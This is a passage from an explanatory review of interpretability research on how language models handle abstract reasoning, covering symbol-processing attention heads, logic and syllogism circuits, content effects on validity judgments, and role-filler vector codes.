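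An ordinary induction head can't solve the ABA version. The current token is the separator "^", and the tokens that followed earlier separators were "ilege", "iac", "yi", "ptest" and "ixe", all of which are wrong. Yang and colleagues propose that three other kinds of head do the work in turn:

- *Symbol abstraction heads*, in early layers, act at the third item of each complete line. At the second "iac", such a head reads from the first "iac" because the two match. It then writes the position of the token it read from, and little about the token itself. The second "iac" and the second "ptest" therefore get the same label, which amounts to "same as the first item", or A.
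- *Symbolic induction heads*, in middle layers, act at the final separator. They read from the third items of the two complete lines, where they find the label A both times, and write a prediction that A comes next.
- *Retrieval heads*, in later layers, also act at the final separator. They use the predicted A to find the token that has this role in the current line, and copy "ks" to the output. (Wu and colleagues use the same name for heads that copy text word for word from a long document.)

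The last step only works if the model has already attached the label A to "ks". Yang and colleagues assume that the model does this by adding a vector for the label to the residual stream at the "ks" position, as earlier research on other tasks suggests, but they don't test this.

### Separating a token from its role

To find these heads, the team patched head outputs between pairs of prompts. One pair changes the role of a token, and the other changes the token that fills a role. With the tokens from the example, and leaving out the separators, the prompts look like this:

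| Prompt | Line 1 | Line 2 | Line 3 | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role pair, first | iac ilege iac | ptest yi ptest | ks ixe | ks |
| Role pair, second | ilege iac iac | yi ptest ptest | ixe ks | ks |
| Token pair, first | iac ilege iac | ptest yi ptest | ks ixe | ks |
| Token pair, second | iac ilege iac | ptest yi ptest | ixe ks | ixe |

In the role pair, both prompts have the same answer, and each complete line ends in the same token as its counterpart in the other prompt. If a head passes on only tokens, patching its output from the second prompt into the first should change nothing. If it passes on roles, the patch should carry over "same as the second item". The second item in the first prompt's last line is "ixe", so the patch should shift the model towards "ixe", which is wrong in both prompts.

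The token pair works the other way round. Both prompts follow ABA, so a head that passes on roles writes the same thing in each, and only a head that passes on the token itself should move the answer from "ks" to "ixe". For both pairs, the score is

score = (logit of "ixe" − logit of "ks") after patching − the same difference before patching

If "ks" leads by 4 before the patch and by 1 after it, the score is 3, even though "ks" still wins.

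Patching the role pair had an effect in early layers at the ends of the complete lines and in middle layers at the final separator. Patching the token pair had its effect in later layers at the final separator. The three-stage account predicts this order. Within those layers, only a small share of the heads had a clear effect, and the three kinds of heads hardly overlapped.

The team then found that symbol abstraction heads read from the first item of the line under ABA and from the second under ABB. Retrieval heads did the same in the unfinished line. Symbolic induction heads read from the ends of the complete lines, more strongly from the second line than the first.

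Yang and colleagues also compared the heads' outputs across prompts that varied tokens and roles separately. The outputs of the first two kinds of head were mostly similar when the role was the same, while those of retrieval heads were mostly similar when the token was the same. But the first two kinds also kept some information about the token. The researchers conclude that the model only approximates symbol processing, and suggest that this token information may help explain why a problem's subject matter affects reasoning in models.

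Finally, they removed heads of each kind, starting with the highest-scoring, and the probability of the right answer soon fell to zero. When they removed the lowest-scoring heads from the same layers, they had to remove almost all of them to do as much damage. This is a weak control, because the lowest-scoring heads are the least likely to matter, but it does show that removing just any heads from those layers would not have been as harmful.

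In the extended version of the study, the team found similar heads in three of four model families. The exception was GPT-2, whose models rarely developed symbol abstraction heads and did poorly on the task. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, a 2026 paper, reports such heads in a small model trained from scratch.

Scores for symbolic induction correlated strongly with the score for FV heads (r = 0.82) but hardly at all with the standard score for induction heads (r = 0.13). Symbolic induction heads therefore seem to be largely the same heads as FV heads, which Opiełka and colleagues found to depend on format. The two results are compatible because a head can ignore which tokens fill a pattern and still depend on how the pattern is laid out. Yang and colleagues used the same layout of tokens and separators throughout this task, so they did not test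 whether the heads depend on layout.

### Whether detecting sameness is just matching

A sceptic could object that the first stage is token matching. To label the second "iac", a head has to detect that the same token appeared earlier, as the duplicate token heads in the indirect-object circuit do. Any system that can find repeats can already do most of what ABA and ABB require.

The objection is right about the first stage but doesn't account for what follows it. The team patched the outputs of symbol abstraction heads from the first two lines, which the model processes before it reaches "ixe". These outputs can't contain anything about "ixe", yet patching them moved the answer towards it. They must have carried something that applies to any pair of tokens, which later heads then applied to new ones. Associations between particular tokens can't explain this, so the result is direct evidence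 of at least approximate role-filler independence.

The heads may still carry something simpler than the word "symbol" suggests. Under these two rules, A is always the first item in the line, and the answer is always the first or second item. An instruction such as "copy the first item" would therefore be enough, and Yang and colleagues propose that the symbol abstraction heads write a position. They also tested letter-string and verbal analogies, where the relation can be something other than sameness. Patching revealed similar stages there, though different tasks may use different heads for them. If so, the model has several mechanisms with a similar design rather than one that handles every abstract rule.

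### A circuit for "A or B implies C"

Solving the problems in *A Implies B*, a 2024 paper, requires more than spotting repeats. A typical problem states that A or B implies C and that D implies E. It then states that A is true, B is false and D is true, and asks for the truth value of C. After a few worked examples, the model has to write a short proof that begins with the relevant fact, "A is true". Before it can write the first letter, it has to find the right rule and then the right fact. Gemma-2-9B produced correct proofs for about 83% of these problems, and Mistral-7B for about 70%.

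The researchers compared this prompt with one that asks about E, which changes the first letter of the proof from A to D. Patching between the two revealed 13 important heads in Gemma-2-9B, which fall into four families:

| Heads | Where they read | Circuit's score without them |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-locating | From the letter in the question to the same letter in the rules | −0.97 |
| Rule-moving | From the end of the prompt to the letter in the question | −0.40 |
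| Fact-processing | From the end of the prompt to the relevant fact | 0.17 |
| Decision | From the end of the prompt to the letter that starts the proof | −1.11 |

To get the scores, the team ran the model on the original prompt but replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with that head's output from the other prompt. A score of 1 means the circuit alone restores the right letter's normal advantage, and −1 means the other prompt's answer has an equally large advantage. The complete circuit scored 0.94, and removing any one family eliminated most or all of that score. Both prompts contain the same rules and facts, so the test covers only processing that depends on the question.

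The team ran two more tests of what the heads respond to. In the first, they changed the order of the two rules, which doesn't affect the answer, and inserted only the rules' keys from the reordered prompt into the original run. The rule-locating heads then matched the wrong position, and patching their keys had the largest effect on the answer. These heads therefore locate the rule that mentions C wherever it appears. In the second test, the team swapped the truth values of the facts, and the fact-processing heads had the largest effect.

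The first step is again token matching, because the C in the question has to match the C in the rule. The later steps depend on what the rule says and which facts are true. In the larger Gemma-2-27B, some heads that read from the words "and" and "or" had a strong effect when the team swapped one word for the other. This swap changes the logical relation and leaves all the letters in place, but it also changes a word, as the swap of "North" for "South" did.

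The team also trained small three-layer models on the same task. These models were nearly perfect even though they combined processing the facts with writing the proof, so the circuit doesn't show that reasoning requires separate stages.

### Heads that apply a condition to a list

Heads can work on random letters without knowledge of the content. *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads* (Sharma, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) studied a general operation that does need such knowledge, picking out the items in a list that meet some condition. Suppose one prompt lists a bus, a peach and a hammer and asks for the fruit, and another lists a plum, a truck and a chair and asks for the vehicle. In Llama-70B, some heads read from "peach" in the first prompt and from "truck" in the second. When the researchers took a head's query from the end of the first prompt and inserted it into the second,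 the head read from "plum" instead.

The query therefore contains the condition, "is a fruit", separately from the list it came with. To find a full set of these *filter heads*, the team trained a mask to choose which heads' queries to transfer. The mask selected 79 heads, fewer than 2% of the model's total. The team then measured how often the transferred queries made the model prefer the item that met the first prompt's condition. When the condition was a kind of object, this happened in 86% of cases. The rate was 0.2% for the same number of FV heads, 8% for concept induction heads, and zero for token induction heads.

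The transfer still succeeded 80% of the time when nothing in the first list met the condition, so the query did not need to contain an answer, such as "peach", and find the most similar item in the new list. Adding the queries for "fruit" and "vehicle" made the model choose a fruit or a vehicle in 65% of cases. When the team swapped the keys of two items in the list, the model usually chose the wrong one of the two. The query therefore holds the condition, and the keys hold the model's information about each item.

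The heads had been selected on questions about kinds of object, and they transferred unevenly to other conditions:

| Condition | Successful transfers |
|---|---|
| Kind of object | 86% |
| A person's profession | 84% |
| The country a landmark is in | 58% |
| A person's nationality | 50% |
| Rhymes with a given word | 4% |

The team tested only examples that the model normally got right, so the model can find rhymes, but it must do so mostly with parts other than the filter heads. Filter heads generalize across meanings, languages and list formats, but not to every kind of condition.

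The model depends on these heads for some tasks and not for others. Removing the 79 heads lowered accuracy on picking out an item from 100% to 22.5%, while removing random heads left it at 99.6%. Accuracy fell less on two other tasks when the heads selected on each task were removed, to 90% for counting the matching items and 99% for checking whether any item matches.

Even for picking out an item, the filter heads matter much less if the question comes before the list, because the model can then mark matching items as it reads them. To test this, Sharma and colleagues replaced the internal vectors for every item with vectors from prompts that asked other questions, so that only one item, a wrong one, carried a mark. The model chose the marked item when the question came first, but the marks had little influence when the question came last. The order of question and list therefore changes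 which mechanism the model mainly uses, even though the correct answer stays the same.

### What real words add to a syllogism

Tasks built from random tokens or letters leave a model no shortcut, so if it answers correctly, some part of it must be applying the rule. A search for the heads behind its correct answers will tend to find that part. The model may use different heads on ordinary questions, where a familiar phrase or a plausible ending might be enough. The filter-head results show that a small change in the prompt can change the method a model uses. To test what a model does when a shortcut is available, researchers need prompts that contain one, and in some of those prompts the shortcut should lead to a different answer from the rule.

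The same syllogism can be written with letters, true statements or false ones. Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, began with letters, as in "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are". The right answer is C, and the main alternative is B, the middle term, which links the two premises. GPT-2 Medium ranked C higher 67% of the time.

The team used two kinds of patching. In one, they replaced the second B with a new letter, which breaks the link between the premises. In the other, they replaced all the letters to find heads that carry them to the end of the prompt. Together with further tests, this suggested a process with four steps:

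1. Some early heads favour B, because B followed "All A are" the first time.
2. At the second B, induction heads detect that the letter has occurred before.
3. At C, a head in layer 11 reads from the second B and writes a vector that lowers the score for B.
4. Mover heads carry this information and the letter C to the end of the prompt, where C overtakes B.

Removing these heads lowered the score for C relative to B. Keeping only these heads and averaging the output of all the others fully restored it. The circuit also worked when the team replaced the letters with numbers, or "All … are" with "Each … is".

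These steps start with a wrong answer based on repetition and then correct it by suppressing a repeated term, much as GPT-2 avoids a repeated name in the indirect-object task. This isn't logic in the textbook sense. Kim and colleagues point out that a human expert would apply rules of inference instead.

The results for other kinds of syllogism also suggest that the model's method is limited. Of the 15 forms that are valid whatever the terms, the circuit met all the team's criteria on only four, which were also the only ones on which the model reached 60% accuracy. GPT-2 Medium did far worse than guessing on some forms. For example, given "No A are B. All C are B. Therefore, no A are", it preferred the correct answer, C, only 4% of the time. In eight of the forms, the first premise puts A before B, so copying what followed A earlier gives the wrong answer. The model's average accuracy was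 29% on these forms and 53% on the seven whose first premise puts B before A. This gap would be expected if the model tended to repeat earlier text, but not if it had an abstract grasp of validity.

The team then tested arguments that used real words, some with true premises ("All men are humans. All humans are mortal") and others with false ones ("All pilots are people. All people are blond"). Removing the circuit hurt performance on both. Keeping only the circuit restored most of the performance when the premises were true, but not when they were false. The model therefore needs something outside the circuit to reach the right answer from false premises, or at least to reach it as confidently as before.

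A further test changed only the subject, such as "men" or "pilots", which has no bearing on the choice between the other two terms. With letters, the change had no effect on average. With real words, it lowered the logit difference by 0.66, though the effect varied widely between examples. Kim and colleagues conclude that additional heads, which carry knowledge about the world, contaminate the abstract circuit. But they did not identify those heads, and the drop could come from simple associations between the subject and the possible answers rather than from beliefs about whether the premises are true.

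More capable models were also affected, but less so. Llama 3.2 1B was right on every syllogism with letters, 81% of those with true premises and 70% of those with false ones. Qwen 2.5 1.5B scored 100%, 99% and 90% on the same three types.

### Validity and plausibility

An argument is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, whether or not the conclusion is true. Both people and models tend to accept arguments with believable conclusions and reject those with unbelievable ones. Psychologists call this a content effect. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi, 2025) measured the content effect in ten models with 1,280 syllogisms. The table shows the accuracy of two of these models when they had to answer immediately.

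| Argument | Conclusion | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | Plausible | 100% | 97% |
| Valid | Implausible | 61% | 61% |
| Invalid | Plausible | 68% | 91% |
| Invalid | Implausible | 98% | 97% |

The content effect is the average advantage that a model gets when plausibility points to the right answer:

content effect = ½ × [(valid plausible − valid implausible) + (invalid implausible − invalid plausible)]

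The score is 0 if plausibility makes no difference to the verdict and 1 if plausibility alone determines it. Qwen2.5-32B scored 0.35 and Qwen3-14B scored 0.21. When the models wrote out their reasoning first, their scores fell to 0.10 and 0.01.

To look for the cause, Bertolazzi and colleagues computed a validity vector by taking the average residual stream on arguments the model labeled valid and subtracting the average on those it labeled invalid. They computed a plausibility vector in a similar way from single statements the model labeled true or false. In the late layers where these vectors could control the model's answers, their cosine similarity was between 0.48 and 0.64 in the two models. The validity vector's similarity to vectors for two unrelated distinctions, such as harmful versus harmless, was between −0.17 and 0.13. In some late layers, adding or subtracting the plausibility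 vector reversed most of the model's answers about validity, and the validity vector did the same to its answers about truth.

The similarity may partly reflect a more general signal for approval. "Valid" and "true" are both positive verdicts with similar everyday meanings, and the vectors only worked in late layers, where the model is preparing its answer. Neither comparison vector fully rules this out. However, across 57 combinations of model and prompt, the content effect was about 0.06 higher for every 0.1 increase in similarity. When models wrote out their reasoning, the content effect almost disappeared, even though the two vectors were about as similar. Similar signals may therefore make the error more likely without making it inevitable.

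Bertolazzi and colleagues also tried to separate the signals. They subtracted the average residual stream on the truth task from that on the validity task, multiplied the difference by 1.5 and added it to the residual stream as the model judged arguments. At the best layer, this reduced the content effect in Qwen2.5-32B from 0.35 to 0.07, but accuracy only rose from 81.6% to 82.2%. The model made nearly as many errors even when plausibility had little influence on it, so plausibility can't be the only thing that prevents it from judging validity correctly.

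### Steering models towards validity

Valentino, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, used a more direct method on smaller models. They averaged the residual stream on syllogisms that a model had classified correctly, subtracted the average on those it had misclassified, and added a multiple of the difference to the residual stream on new problems. In Llama 3.2 1B, accuracy rose from 58% to 74%, and the content effect, which they define somewhat differently, fell from 44 points to 6. Gemma 2 9B became less biased but slightly less accurate.

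Two of the eight models didn't improve when answering without examples, because adding the vector generally improved accuracy on invalid arguments and subtracting it improved accuracy on valid ones. In these models, the vector apparently did little more than make one of the two verdicts more likely.

The team therefore developed a method called K-CAST, which chooses between adding and subtracting for each argument. It finds the training arguments whose internal vectors are most similar to those of the new one, and takes a vote among them on whether the new one is valid. This raised the accuracy of Llama 3.2 3B, one of the two models that hadn't improved, from 78% to 93%. The vote probably accounts for much of this gain, since the steering mostly pushes the model towards the vote's result. But the vote is based on the model's own internal vectors, so these must contain information about validity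 that the model doesn't fully use in its answers, or at least about which familiar form of syllogism the argument has.

If the original vector captured valid reasoning in general, it should also help with other logical problems. Valentino and colleagues tested this on three models using ProntoQA, a set of made-up problems that require deduction from several premises. Accuracy rose from 50% to 54% in Llama 3.2 1B and from 54% to 56% in Qwen 2.5 7B, but fell from 62% to 52% in Gemma 2 9B. None of the three improved on a second benchmark, which tests whether models detect when formal logic and common sense conflict.

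## When networks learn abstract structure and when they learn surface statistics

Large language models contain symbol abstraction heads, which label tokens by their role in a pattern, and also heads whose effect changes with details that don't affect the correct answer. Researchers can't tell from a finished model which features of its training data led to each kind of head, and retraining a large model many times on different data would be far too expensive. They can afford to run this experiment on small networks, where they can also choose every training example.

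### Learning a rule from scratch

In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb used a short version of the ABA and ABB task. A typical prompt is "iac ilege iac ks ixe". The first three tokens follow ABA, so the next token should be "ks". If the third token were "ilege", the rule would be ABB and the answer would be "ixe". Most of the networks were transformers with the same design as GPT-2 small.

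The trained transformers had symbol abstraction heads like those in large models, but no symbolic induction heads or retrieval heads. Instead, their later layers rotated the vector at the last position until the token the rule required lined up with the model's output. Models that share the abstraction step can therefore use quite different steps after it.

To find out whether a network represents a role in the same way for all tokens, the researchers swapped the role at the third token:

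new vector = old vector − average vector for ABA + average vector for ABB

They took each average over 1,000 prompts and used the same tokens for both rules, so the difference between the averages reflects only the rule. They made the change in every layer at once and did not change the tokens. The flip rate is the share of new prompts on which the network gives the answer for the opposite rule, such as "ixe" instead of "ks". A high rate shows that one vector can change the role regardless of the tokens. A low rate is harder to interpret, because the network may represent the rule elsewhere or in a form that averaging destroys.

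| Training data | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| 50 tokens, 2 rules | 0% |
| 100 tokens, 2 rules | 5% |
| 100 tokens, 10 rules | 95% |
| 500 tokens or more, 2 rules | Close to 100% |

Li and Webb took these measurements when each network first reached 95% accuracy on prompts outside its training set, so the networks with 100 tokens and two rules could solve new problems with almost no sign of a shared role vector. More rules helped a great deal, but the ten rules were also longer patterns, such as ABABA and ABCBA, so the number of rules may not explain the whole improvement.

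Another experiment tied tokens to roles. In the most extreme version, half of the tokens appeared only as A during training and the other half only as B, so a network could succeed by learning each token's role, without comparing the tokens in the example. The flip rate fell from 98% when any token could fill either role to near 0% when every token had a fixed role, while accuracy on familiar data stayed near its maximum.

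Some of the fall may come from the unfamiliar prompts, because the researchers measured accuracy on familiar prompts but the flip rate on prompts with the roles reversed. The flip rate in these training curves also reached 98%, whereas models with the same 100 tokens and two rules had a flip rate of only 5% in the vocabulary experiment. The paper doesn't explain the difference, though the models here had 5 million training prompts instead of 2 million.

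The reversed prompts also test the networks' behaviour without averaging vectors. In these prompts, every token that had always been A appeared as B, and vice versa. Networks with a 100-token vocabulary failed if every token had kept a fixed role in training. Networks with a much larger vocabulary passed no matter how strongly the training data had tied tokens to roles. Memorising the roles of 10,000 tokens is probably harder than learning to compare three tokens, so the larger vocabulary may have made the networks less likely to memorise.

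### A late switch, and networks without attention

With small vocabularies, the flip rate eventually rose sharply if training continued. With a 50-token vocabulary, this took about 6.5 times as many steps as reaching 95% accuracy. The small networks that learned modular addition also switched from one solution to another during training, but their test scores improved when they switched. In the small-vocabulary case, the scores were already high, so measuring only accuracy would have missed the change.

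A smaller transformer, with two layers and about half a million parameters, skipped the early phase. When it first solved the task with 50 tokens, its flip rate was already 96%, compared with 0% for the model with 86 million parameters. Li and Webb suggest that the smaller network lacked the capacity for the statistical solution. It needed more steps to solve the task, but its result is a reason not to assume that a larger network will find the more abstract solution first.

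Attention was unnecessary. A network made only of MLP layers, which receives all the tokens at once, reached a flip rate of 100% in all five runs, though it needed about 40,000 steps to reach full accuracy, against 20,000 for the transformer. Tying tokens to roles lowered its flip rate too, and with 100 tokens it also did worse on the reversed prompts. The swap is a cruder test in this network, which has no separate vector for the third token, so the researchers had to change its whole internal state. But the reversed prompts don't depend on the swap, and with 10,000 tokens the network answered them perfectly.

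Another task gave the same overall result. Given "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", a network has to answer "tall", so it must link each person to the right description. Li and Webb tested whether swapping a vector for "first pair" with one for "second pair" would change the answer. It always did when tokens could be either people or descriptions, but only 44% of the time when each token had a fixed role.

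These results come from small networks trained on artificial tasks, and it isn't obvious what they imply for a model trained on the internet. Ordinary text has an enormous vocabulary and many patterns, which should favour learning abstract roles. But particular words also tend to fill particular roles. Teachers usually teach and glasses usually break, so a model can often predict a word's role from the word itself.

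### A definition of pattern matching

So far "shortcut" has meant any solution that relies on particular tokens. Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, give pattern matching a precise definition. An invented example shows the idea:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Where was Ann's mother born? | Leeds |
| Where was Bob's aunt born? | Leeds |
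| Where does Ann's mother work? | The post office |
| Where does Bob's aunt work? | Not in the training data |

"Ann's mother" and "Bob's aunt" lead to the same answer in the one context they share. A learner that treats the two phrases as interchangeable will answer "the post office" to the last question. That answer is correct if both phrases refer to the same woman, but one shared birthplace is weak evidence that they do.

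Chang and colleagues call two fragments functionally *k*-equivalent in a set of data if they meet two conditions:

1. The data contain at least *k* pairs of inputs that are identical except that one has the first fragment where the other has the second.
2. Both inputs in every such pair have the same output.

The *k*-coverage of the training data is the set of inputs that a learner can reach from a training example by swapping equivalent fragments any number of times. Pattern matching means generalizing by such swaps, so it can't extend beyond the *k*-coverage.

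This definition of pattern matching is broader than relying on words that often occur together. A pattern matcher in this sense can treat two phrases with no words in common as equivalent and answer questions it has never seen. The definition also describes what the data support, regardless of the network's internal structure.

The team trained transformers from scratch on artificial two-step questions of this kind:

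answer = f₂(f₁(x₁, x₂), x₃)

In the example, f₁ maps "Ann" and "mother" to a particular woman, and f₂ maps that woman and "work" to the post office. The researchers assigned the outputs of both functions at random, so there was no other regularity for the networks to learn. With 50 tokens and 10,000 training examples, the networks learned fastest on questions whose fragments shared many contexts. They never did better than chance on questions outside the coverage.

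Inside the network, fragments with the same intermediate answer had similar vectors, and the vectors were more similar when the training data contained more evidence that the fragments were equivalent. The network had in effect formed a representation of the woman, though no training example named her. Pattern matching can therefore produce a representation that doesn't depend on the original wording.

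The main theoretical result concerns how much data this takes. Suppose a task has *n* tokens and a learner needs *k* shared contexts before it treats two fragments as equivalent. To answer every new combination of familiar steps, the learner needs a number of training examples that grows roughly as

N ≈ nᶜ, where c = 2.5 − 0.5/k

The exponent is 2 if the learner needs one shared context, 2.25 if it needs two, and approaches 2.5 as it needs more. The formula omits slowly growing factors and holds for large *n*. Chang and colleagues also prove that learners that need at least two contexts can't learn some two-step tasks from substantially fewer examples. They measured an exponent of 2.26, which means that doubling the number of tokens requires about 4.8 times as many examples. The exponent stayed about the same as the networks grew from 68 million to 1.5 billion parameters, so a larger network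 didn't make up for missing data. The networks needed less data when they were made to write out intermediate answers.

Li and Webb's reversed prompts show another kind of generalization. When every token has a fixed role in training, the reversed prompts put tokens in positions where they never occurred. No chain of swaps can reach such a prompt, because every swap requires both fragments to have appeared in that position. The networks with large vocabularies still answered these prompts correctly, so they went beyond pattern matching as Chang and colleagues define it. Chang and colleagues mention two other ways to generalize: using a general property of a function, such as the fact that order doesn't affect a sum, and reusing the same computation in several places. Checking whether any two tokens are the same seems to need something like this.

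### Correct answers from context-dependent representations

Chang and colleagues also studied tasks in which the token x₂ both helps determine the intermediate answer and enters the second step directly. In these tasks, two fragments with the same intermediate answer are interchangeable only if they also share x₂.

The networks did badly on this task even with nearly all possible combinations in the training data. After 36,000 passes through the data, one of them reached 96% accuracy, but it still had separate representations of each intermediate answer for different values of x₂, instead of a single one. Making the network write out the intermediate answer helped only partly.

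This network was nearly always right, although its internal representations depended on a detail that an ideal solution would have ignored at that stage. It had seen almost every case, so its success doesn't show that it had an abstract method. But it does raise the possibility that a system can be abstract as a whole even when its parts respond to content.

Studdiford and Lupyan acknowledge this possibility, which an invented example can illustrate. Suppose that with "painting" in the sentence, head A adds 2.5 to the logit difference and head B adds 0.5. With "mountain", head A adds 1 and head B adds 2. The total is 3 both times, so the noun doesn't affect the answer, even though each head is sensitive to content. But if an experimenter patches head A's "mountain" output into the "painting" sentence, the logit difference falls to 1.5.

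### Role-filler codes

A better-developed account than cancelling heads starts from the problem of how a vector can record who did what to whom. If the vector for a sentence were just the sum of its word vectors, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would have the same vector. In 1987 the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed the tensor product representation to solve this. Each word (the filler) and each position in the structure (the role) has its own vector. The method multiplies every number in a word's vector by every number in its role's vector, then adds up the results for all the words.

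Suppose the vectors for three animals are cat = (1, 2), dog = (3, 1) and cow = (0, 3), and the vectors for two roles are chaser = (1, 1) and chased = (1, −1). Then

- cat as chaser = (1×1, 1×1, 2×1, 2×1) = (1, 1, 2, 2)
- dog as chased = (3×1, 3×−1, 1×1, 1×−1) = (3, −3, 1, −1)
- cat chases dog = (4, −2, 3, 1)

The average of the first two numbers and the average of the last two together give the chaser, while half the difference within each pair gives the animal it chases.

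| Sentence | Vector | Averages (chaser) | Half-differences (chased) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat chases dog | (4, −2, 3, 1) | (1, 2), cat | (3, 1), dog |
| Dog chases cat | (4, 2, 3, −1) | (3, 1), dog | (1, 2), cat |
| Cow chases dog | (3, −3, 4, 2) | (0, 3), cow | (3, 1), dog |

The rules for building and reading the vector work for any animal, including one that has never appeared in a sentence before, so the system has role-filler independence. But replacing the cat with a cow changes all four numbers, and the first number stays at 4 when the cat and the dog exchange roles. An experimenter who tested only the first number would find that it changes with the animals but not with who is chasing whom, and might wrongly conclude that the system doesn't represent the relation.

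Zhang and McCoy (2026) argue in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* that role-filler codes also explain why common research methods work. A linear classifier that identifies the subject of a sentence works much like the averages in the table. Classifiers that Zhang and McCoy built directly from a role-filler formula were about as accurate as ordinary trained ones. Studdiford and Lupyan cite this paper for the idea that content-sensitive mechanisms could produce abstract behaviour.

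Zhang and McCoy did the same for activation patching. One of their prompts was "the actor will see the student. the student will be seen by the", which a model should complete with "actor". Ordinary patching replaces a vector with the one from a prompt about a linguist. They instead computed the replacement by subtracting "actor as subject" from the original vector and adding "linguist as subject". Across layers and positions, the effects of the two methods had a correlation above 0.999 in all three language models they tested.

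On this account, the effect of swapping a word depends on the word's role. In the animal example, replacing the cat with a cow adds (−1, −1, 1, 1) if the cat is the chaser and (−1, 1, 1, −1) if the cat is being chased. A patching experiment that swaps nouns could therefore produce large effects in a completely systematic code. However, Zhang and McCoy patched whole vectors rather than single heads, so their results don't show which heads, if any, use such a code.

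### Replacing the vectors in GPT-OSS

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested how well a role-filler formula can replace a large model's own vectors. They used GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, on six tasks: arithmetic, syllogisms, predicting the output of short programs, and three kinds of grammatical change, such as turning a sentence into the passive.

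The team first fitted a formula to the model's vectors in each layer, assuming that the vector at each position encodes the current word and all the earlier ones, each with a role. The roles depend on the task. In a sentence, one role might be "the subject noun, as encoded at the verb's position". The team then replaced the question's vectors in every layer with the formula's output and let the model write its answer from those. They left the vectors for the instructions and worked examples unchanged because that text was the same for every question.

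Average accuracy with the formula stayed within 2.36 percentage points of the model's own accuracy on every task, with the largest gap in arithmetic. Formulas that ignored the words' roles, or that recorded only the current word at each position, did worse. Roles based on word order did nearly as well on the grammatical tasks, so a good score for the grammatical roles doesn't by itself show that the model uses grammar.

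McCoy and colleagues also used the fitted formula to edit one part of a question without changing the rest. For −2 + 3 × −4, they subtracted the vectors for 3 in its role and added those for 8, which should change the answer from −14 to −34. Edits of this type worked 97.8% of the time. Other edits changed a word's role instead of the word itself. For example, they moved the adjective in "The economists stopped the polite tourists", so the model should respond as if the economists had been polite. Edits of this type worked 98% of the time. The average success rate across 31 types of edit was 90.3%.

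To check whether such edits only changed word order, the team used pairs of sentences like these:

- The dancer behind the *popular* tutor recognizes the librarian.
- The dancer recognizes the *popular* tutor behind the librarian.

In both sentences, the edit moves "popular" from fifth to eighth place, so that it describes the librarian. But the librarian is the object of the verb in the first sentence and part of a phrase about the tutor in the second. If only word order mattered, the edit for one sentence should work just as well on the other. Edits worked at least 94% of the time on the structure they were meant for. On the other structure, most worked less than 10% of the time, although some involving relative clauses worked up to 61%. The model's vectors therefore depend on sentence structure, but they don't always separate one structure clearly from another.

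### Whether a good approximation is the mechanism

A formula can reproduce a network's behaviour without describing how the network works. McCoy and colleagues demonstrate this with a network they built to have no systematic code. It gave every pairing of a letter and a position its own random vector, so the vector for "C in third place" was unrelated to the one for "C in second place". The role-filler formula still approximated this network almost perfectly on the pairings it had been fitted to.

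However, it failed completely on new pairings, which suggests a better test. The team refitted the formula without certain words in certain roles, then checked whether it could predict the vectors for the missing combinations. On five of the six tasks, it predicted GPT-OSS's vectors much better than it could for a network of unrelated pairings. Arithmetic was the exception, so the evidence for a systematic code is weaker there, despite the close match in accuracy.

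The test examines how GPT-OSS arranges information about combinations it has probably seen many times, so it doesn't show that the model can handle new ones. Other studies have found that networks often make mistakes when a familiar word appears in a position where they have never seen it. McCoy and colleagues suggest that training may produce the systematic arrangement only for the combinations it includes. If so, a model could have a systematic role-filler code for those combinations and still fail on others.

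The formula may also include information that the network doesn't record. If a network records only a word's place from the left, a formula that includes its place from both ends will fit just as well, because the place from the right can go unused. A successful fit also doesn't show which heads or MLPs produced the vectors. McCoy and colleagues don't claim that the network multiplies word vectors by role vectors, and they compare their work to describing the structure of a feather without explaining how feathers grow.

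The edits and the missing combinations answer part of the objection, since a formula that merely imitated the final answers would not be expected to predict the effect of changing a single role. But they support only an approximate code. In a separate test, the team trained a small network to reconstruct complex sentences from the vector that a language model forms at the full stop. The network got 71% of the sentences exactly right with vectors from a middle layer of GPT-OSS, and 96% when the researchers replaced those vectors with the formula's approximations. Most likely, the model's vectors follow the role-filler pattern with some distortion, which the formula removes. McCoy and colleagues think the distortion could be noise, but could also help the model combine strict structure with looser statistical knowledge.

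### From single heads to whole models

If role-filler codes are common, finding content-sensitive heads doesn't show that a model lacks abstract structure. A head may write information about a particular noun, and later layers may combine that information with the relation in the same way for every noun. To rule this out, an experimenter would have to trace the head's output and check whether later layers process different nouns differently.

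Searches that test one part at a time may also find content more easily than structure. When McCoy and colleagues changed a word in GPT-OSS, editing the vectors at that word's own position worked nearly as well as editing all the later positions too. When they changed a word's role, editing only its own position worked much worse. Information about structure was spread over many positions, so editing just one had less effect. They edited positions rather than heads, but the same problem could arise with heads.

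Content-sensitive heads can still make a model's answers depend on irrelevant details. In the example with heads A and B, the noun had no effect on the answer because the two changes cancelled. When Kim and colleagues changed the irrelevant subject in syllogisms with real words, the logit difference in GPT-2 Medium fell on average, so the changes inside the model can't have cancelled completely. The model may still contain an abstract mechanism that something else overrides.

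A model can contain heads that track roles accurately and still give an answer that depends on content, because other heads and MLPs contribute to the same logits. The circuit for syllogisms in GPT-2 Medium worked when the terms were arbitrary letters, but it could not account for the model's answers when the premises were false statements about the world.

How far a role-filler code extends may also depend on the task. All six of the GPT-OSS tasks have exact rules that a short program could follow perfectly. Everyday questions, such as whether a falling glass will break, don't have such rules, and details that are irrelevant in one case matter in the next. A model could use a fairly clean role-filler code for arithmetic and grammar while its predictions about what will break still depend on the particular objects. Fitting a role-filler formula to a model's vectors for everyday questions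 would help locate any errors. If the formula reproduced the model's wrong answers and its roles could be edited independently of the nouns, the vectors would be correct and the errors would come from how later layers use them. If not, the model would already have mixed up the noun and the relation while processing the question.

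## Models that write out their reasoning

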